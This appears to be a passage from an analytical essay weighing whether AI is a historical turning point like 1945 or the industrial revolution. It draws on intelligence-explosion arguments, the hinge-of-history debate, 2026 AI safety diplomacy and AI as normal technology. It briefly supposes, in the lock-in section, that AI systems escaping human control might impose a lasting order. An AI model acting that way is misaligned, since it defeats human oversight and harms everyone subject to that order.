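Later editions of Global Trends gave AI more attention than the 2012 report did. In 2017 the National Intelligence Council warned that automation and AI might change industries faster than economies could adjust. By 2021 it expected AI and biotechnology to give first movers an advantage. But it still treated AI as one development among many, and used historical comparisons only for power, war and disease.

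Political leaders have since compared AI itself with major historical events. On 24 November 2025 Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, which directs the Department of Energy to combine federal supercomputers and scientific data into a platform for AI-driven research. The order describes the task as a historic national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs.

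This comparison is about how hard the government should try, and Trump could make it without believing that AI will change relations among states as much as nuclear weapons did. The two programmes are also quite different. The Manhattan Project had one main product and a wartime deadline, whereas the order calls for the department to list at least 20 scientific and technological challenges. The council had listed 1945, the year of the first atomic bombs, because it was uncertain what form the peace would take, not because of a new technology.

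Other official comparisons concern the size of AI's effects. In October 2023, days before Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said AI would be as transformative as the industrial revolution, electricity or the internet. In July 2025 the White House went further in *America's AI Action Plan*, promising an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance at once. The closest parallel in Global Trends 2030 is the council's comparison with the late 18th century, when Britain began to industrialise, rather than its list of 1815, 1919, 1945 and 1989. Like the council, Sunak and the White House wanted to persuade people to act, so their use of these comparisons is only weak evidence that the comparisons are right.

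## Whether AI is a comparable or greater turning point

Researchers were comparing AI with the industrial revolution years before Sunak and the White House did. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Holden Karnofsky, who led the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy at the time, wanted to know which causes could affect the most people most deeply. He asked what the most significant developments in history had been, and named these two revolutions but no peace settlement.

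Karnofsky added a more detailed definition because "comparable" leaves a lot to judgement. AI would count as transformative if it could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that drives such a transition. It would also count if it could do the work that made up most full-time jobs in 2016 at about the cost of employing people, or if AI-based surveillance or weapons drove such a transition themselves. He thought there was at least a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI within 20 years.

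### A larger kind of event

Industrialisation was a much larger change than any peace settlement, because it altered how most people lived as well as relations among states. It also helped bring about two of the council's turning points, 1919 and 1945. The wars that led to them were largely contests of industrial production, and the United States could lead the 1945 settlement partly because its factories outproduced everyone else's. If AI is a change on the scale of industrialisation, it could cause several turning points like 1945. The introduction to Global Trends 2030 makes a comparison on that scale, to the late 18th century, but that passage is not about AI.

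An event can be larger than another without its outcome being more open. No conference settled the terms of industrialisation, and it is hard to name a short period when a few people's choices decided whether it would happen. Open Philanthropy noted that the eventual effects of industrialisation may have been essentially guaranteed by 1810, although most of them came later. That sounds more like the slow causes that Capoccia and Kelemen distinguished from critical junctures. Karnofsky's definition is about size, whereas the council listed its four years because their outcomes were undecided. Showing that AI is also a turning point in the council's sense requires explaining why choices made during the transition would matter unusually much.

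### Decades of progress in a few years

The philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argued in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI able to replace human researchers would probably compress a century of technological progress into less than ten years.

Their argument compares the growth of human and AI research effort. Human effort grows by about 4 per cent a year. When they wrote, the computing power needed to run a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year, and companies were increasing the computing power available to run models about two and a half times a year. Together these trends let the number of AI "researchers" grow about 25-fold a year. This growth hardly affects science while AI can do little of a researcher's work. Once AI does as much research as all human researchers together, total research effort starts to grow at close to the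 AI rate.

MacAskill and Moorhouse then allowed for diminishing returns, because discoveries get harder to make and researchers working at the same time get in one another's way. They estimated that to make a century of progress in a decade, research effort would have to grow about 600-fold, nearly doubling every year. In their conservative scenario, developers can no longer scale up training and AI doesn't accelerate its own improvement. Even so, AI research effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold over the decade.

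Experiments, factories and drug trials would still take time. MacAskill and Moorhouse answered that this would hold back some fields much more than mathematics or computer science, and that plentiful AI labour could get more out of each experiment. To be careful, they raised the requirement to a 10,000-fold increase, which their conservative scenario still exceeds a thousand times over. But this large margin is all in thinking, which may not help much if some experiments can't be hurried. Nobody knows how many important experiments are like that.

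MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrated what such a pace would do to politics by imagining the century after 1925 running ten times as fast. The Second World War would last about seven months. Governments would set up the United Nations, the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank, NATO and the forerunner of the European Union in under eight months. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the crisis, believed that the United States would have chosen a much riskier course if it had had to decide within 24 hours. People can't deliberate ten times as fast, so their decisions would probably get worse. MacAskill and Moorhouse thought an intelligence explosion would leave no time for the trial and error that the council saw in earlier transitions.

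They also argued that some of these decisions could last an extremely long time because of lock-in, where an arrangement becomes very hard to change once established. A ruler with a loyal AI army and bureaucracy would not depend, as dictators always have, on soldiers and officials who might desert, and could copy the regime's values exactly. Two states could have AI systems enforce a treaty indefinitely, even if both came to regret it. If one country or coalition became stronger than all the others combined, no outside rival could overturn its arrangements.

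If this is right, AI has far more temporal leverage than anything the council foresaw. A ten-year intelligence explosion would match the Paris peace conference's ratio if the resulting order lasted 200 years, and Vienna's if it lasted about 510. MacAskill and Moorhouse think an order could last that long.

The case for lock-in is weaker than the case for speed because it depends on machines keeping the same values through many copies and upgrades. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves wrote that there is no widely agreed way to align advanced AI, that is, to give it the goals its makers intend, and a dictator would face the same difficulty. This makes it harder to believe that whoever leads at the crucial time could lock in the future they wanted, though AI systems that escaped human control might impose a lasting order of their own.

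### Sudden power without a victory

The winners Ikenberry described gained their windfall of power through war, but AI could provide one without a war. MacAskill and Moorhouse described how accelerating growth might turn a country's or company's small lead into a large one, and how the leader might then secure scarce resources before others saw their value.

Ikenberry's other conditions are missing. States that had fallen behind in AI would not have lost a war. They would keep their governments, armies and in some cases nuclear weapons, so they could refuse terms that a defeated country has to accept. The UN, the International Monetary Fund and NATO would still exist, and members would defend the rights they already have in them. There would also be no surrender or armistice to mark the end of the contest and the time to negotiate.

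In Ikenberry's account, the winner accepts limits on its power because it expects its advantage to fade, but a state or company that expects its lead in AI to grow has a reason to put off any bargain. The best time to agree on limits is therefore probably before anyone knows who will lead, while every side might still need the protection. MacAskill and Moorhouse likewise said people have to work on agreements to share power before an intelligence explosion. By contrast, the peacemakers of 1815, 1919 and 1945 did most of their bargaining when they knew, or very nearly knew, who had won.

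Ikenberry's theory is about states, so it fits even less well if the windfall goes to a company. A company can't reassure weaker countries by joining an alliance with them, so they would have to rely on its home government to restrain it. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, raised this problem at a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) quotes him calling the shift of power from states to a few companies and individuals "the biggest transfer of power in the history of humankind". He said that the institutions founded after the Second World War were not adequately equipped for this.

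Two weeks earlier, French President Emmanuel Macron had hosted the signing of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories promised to create a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models and to share warnings about serious incidents. Developers also promised to build in ways to shut their models down. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six governments and ten companies. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments, including Britain and Japan, and by 23 November Macron counted 18 heads of state and government.

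Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reported that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed the declaration, which set no shared limits on risk. The Paris Call began among countries that mostly trail in AI, whereas in 1945 the strongest state led the founding of the new institutions. Trump had instead brought executives together in September to sign an agreement that focused mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

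OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Paris Call, so some leading companies accepted limits. But they agreed to support outside evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves them a good deal of discretion. Macron proposed to strengthen the principles by making them a condition of market access. That might partly make up for the lack of a victor, if enough large markets joined.

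Guterres asked UN members to develop a broader framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). They had not begun negotiating it, and he was due to leave office at the end of December. The San Francisco conference of 1945 took only about two months to agree on the UN Charter, but the great powers had drafted much of it the year before, while they were winning a war together.

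Guterres's speech to the Security Council the next day suggests a more encouraging precedent. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he cited aviation, medicine and nuclear energy as technologies that earned trust through accountability. Governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957 without a peace settlement, and the United States and the Soviet Union both joined despite the Cold War. Rules for AI could come about the same way, but the agency was founded twelve years after the first atomic bombs, which is longer than the whole of MacAskill and Moorhouse's compressed century.

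### The hinge of history

Some philosophers have considered a bolder claim, that people alive now have unusually great influence over the whole long-run future. *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (MacAskill, 2020) begins with Derek Parfit's 2011 statement that "we live during the hinge of history". Parfit thought that humanity would soon have even greater powers to transform itself, and that it would survive its most dangerous and decisive period if it acted wisely in the next few centuries.

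MacAskill doubted that the present is the most influential time. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary*, he gives two main arguments. The first is that humanity may last a very long time, so a great many periods could be the most influential. Before we weigh the specific evidence, any given period is therefore very unlikely to be the most influential. The second is that people have become better able to influence the future as they have learned more, so later generations will probably have more influence than we do.

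If history will contain 10,000 centuries, each equally likely to be the most influential, the prior for ours is 1 in 10,000, or odds of 1 to 9,999. MacAskill's earlier forum post *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019) treated a probability above 10 per cent as significant, and 10 per cent is odds of 1 to 9. Reaching 10 per cent requires evidence that is 9,999 ÷ 9, or about 1,100, times more likely if ours is the most influential century than if it is not. Ten heads in a row is roughly that strong as evidence that a coin has two heads rather than being fair.

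The philosopher Toby Ord replied that the prior should favour early times. Extinction or a complete lock-in can settle the future only once, and if each century carries some unknown chance of this, it is more likely to happen early than late. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula, shows roughly how much this matters. It gives an event that hasn't happened in n centuries a 1/(n + 2) chance of happening in the next. If we count the 100 centuries since farming began, the chance is 1 in 102, and evidence favouring the event by about 11 to 1 is enough to raise it to 10 per cent. If we count the 3,000 centuries since our species appeared, the chance is 1 in 3,002, and the evidence has to be about 333 to 1. Neither starting point is obviously right.

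Karnofsky replies that present growth can't last long. If the world economy grew by 2 per cent a year for another 8,200 years, it would be about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size, and the galaxy probably has fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms. Fast growth has already lasted about three centuries, so at most about 85 of the 10,000 centuries can be like ours. If the most influential century has to be one of those, the prior rises to 1 in 85, and reaching 10 per cent takes evidence of about 9 to 1 instead of about 1,100 to 1.

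A period of fast growth is not necessarily the most important one, since a slow-growing civilisation on many planets might face a more important choice than any of ours, and growth could also fade without settling anything. In *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, Karnofsky argued that AI could set off an explosion of growth that ends in a very stable civilisation spread across the galaxy. The period in which people develop such AI would then be crucial in determining that civilisation's values and who runs it. This argument also relies on lock-in, so the growth figures are weaker evidence for the hinge claim to anyone who doubts lock-in.

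Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, criticised both of MacAskill's arguments and found ambiguities in his definition of influence. MacAskill measured influence by how much good people could expect to do by spending money directly. This measure suits a donor deciding whether to give now or later, but it would be an odd one for the statesmen of 1945.

AI could be a major turning point without making this the most influential century of all. MacAskill's doubts about the hinge are therefore consistent with his later work on the intelligence explosion. More modest claims have higher base rates and need much less evidence:

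| Claim | Rough base rate | Evidence needed to reach 10% | Evidence needed to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| This decade is comparable to 1815, 1919, 1945 or 1989 | 4 of the 20 decades from the 1810s to the 2000s | None | 4 to 1 |
| This century is comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution | 2 of about 100 centuries | About 5 to 1 | 49 to 1 |
| This century is the most influential of all | 1 of 10,000 centuries | About 1,100 to 1 | 9,999 to 1 |

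These base rates are crude, because the council chose its four years with hindsight and the agricultural revolution took thousands of years. But they differ so much from row to row that a good argument against the claim that we live at the hinge of history may not count against comparing AI with 1945.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that AI will cause a sudden break. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compared it with electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal but took decades. They distinguished between inventing methods, turning them into useful products, and getting people and organisations to adopt those products. Even if new methods arrive quickly, hospitals and courts have to test products, retrain staff and change their rules. Electric motors brought factories little benefit for decades,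 until owners redesigned the buildings and reorganised the work. If AI spreads like this, governments will have time for trial and error, and a lead in research won't quickly bring a large gain in power.

People who expect an intelligence explosion reply that AI can have large effects before most of the economy adopts it. The companies that build AI can use it in their own research straight away, without persuading a hospital or a court to adopt it. MacAskill and Moorhouse argued that the overall pace of technology depends on the average field rather than the slowest. This reply is good on the speed of research but less convincing about power, because a company with much better models still has to use them outside the laboratory, where it may meet the obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor described.

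MacAskill and Moorhouse thought there was a roughly even chance that AI's improvements to its own software would lead to further improvements at an accelerating rate. For that to happen, each doubling of research effort has to at least double the software's performance. Otherwise progress levels off after an early spurt. They noted that the length of the machine-learning tasks that leading models could generally complete was then doubling about every seven months. But they acknowledged that such tests use well-defined problems with quick feedback, whereas real researchers have to choose between directions and often wait days for an experiment to finish.

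Research could speed up while adoption stays slow. According to allAfrica, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said at the Barbados summit in November 2026 that AI was in some ways "moving faster than the speed of safety", but that it needed to spread faster, especially in the global South. This is one executive's impression, and his company sells AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor would expect slow adoption, but it would be weak evidence against an intelligence explosion, in which laboratories would automate their own research before the rest of the economy changed much. Income per person in Britain was also growing slowly in 1810, during the Industrial Revolution. Faster AI research would support MacAskill and Moorhouse on the pace of research but leave Narayanan and Kapoor's account of adoption largely intact. A better test is whether an acceleration reaches work that depends on physical experiments,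 factories and large organisations, and how many years that takes.
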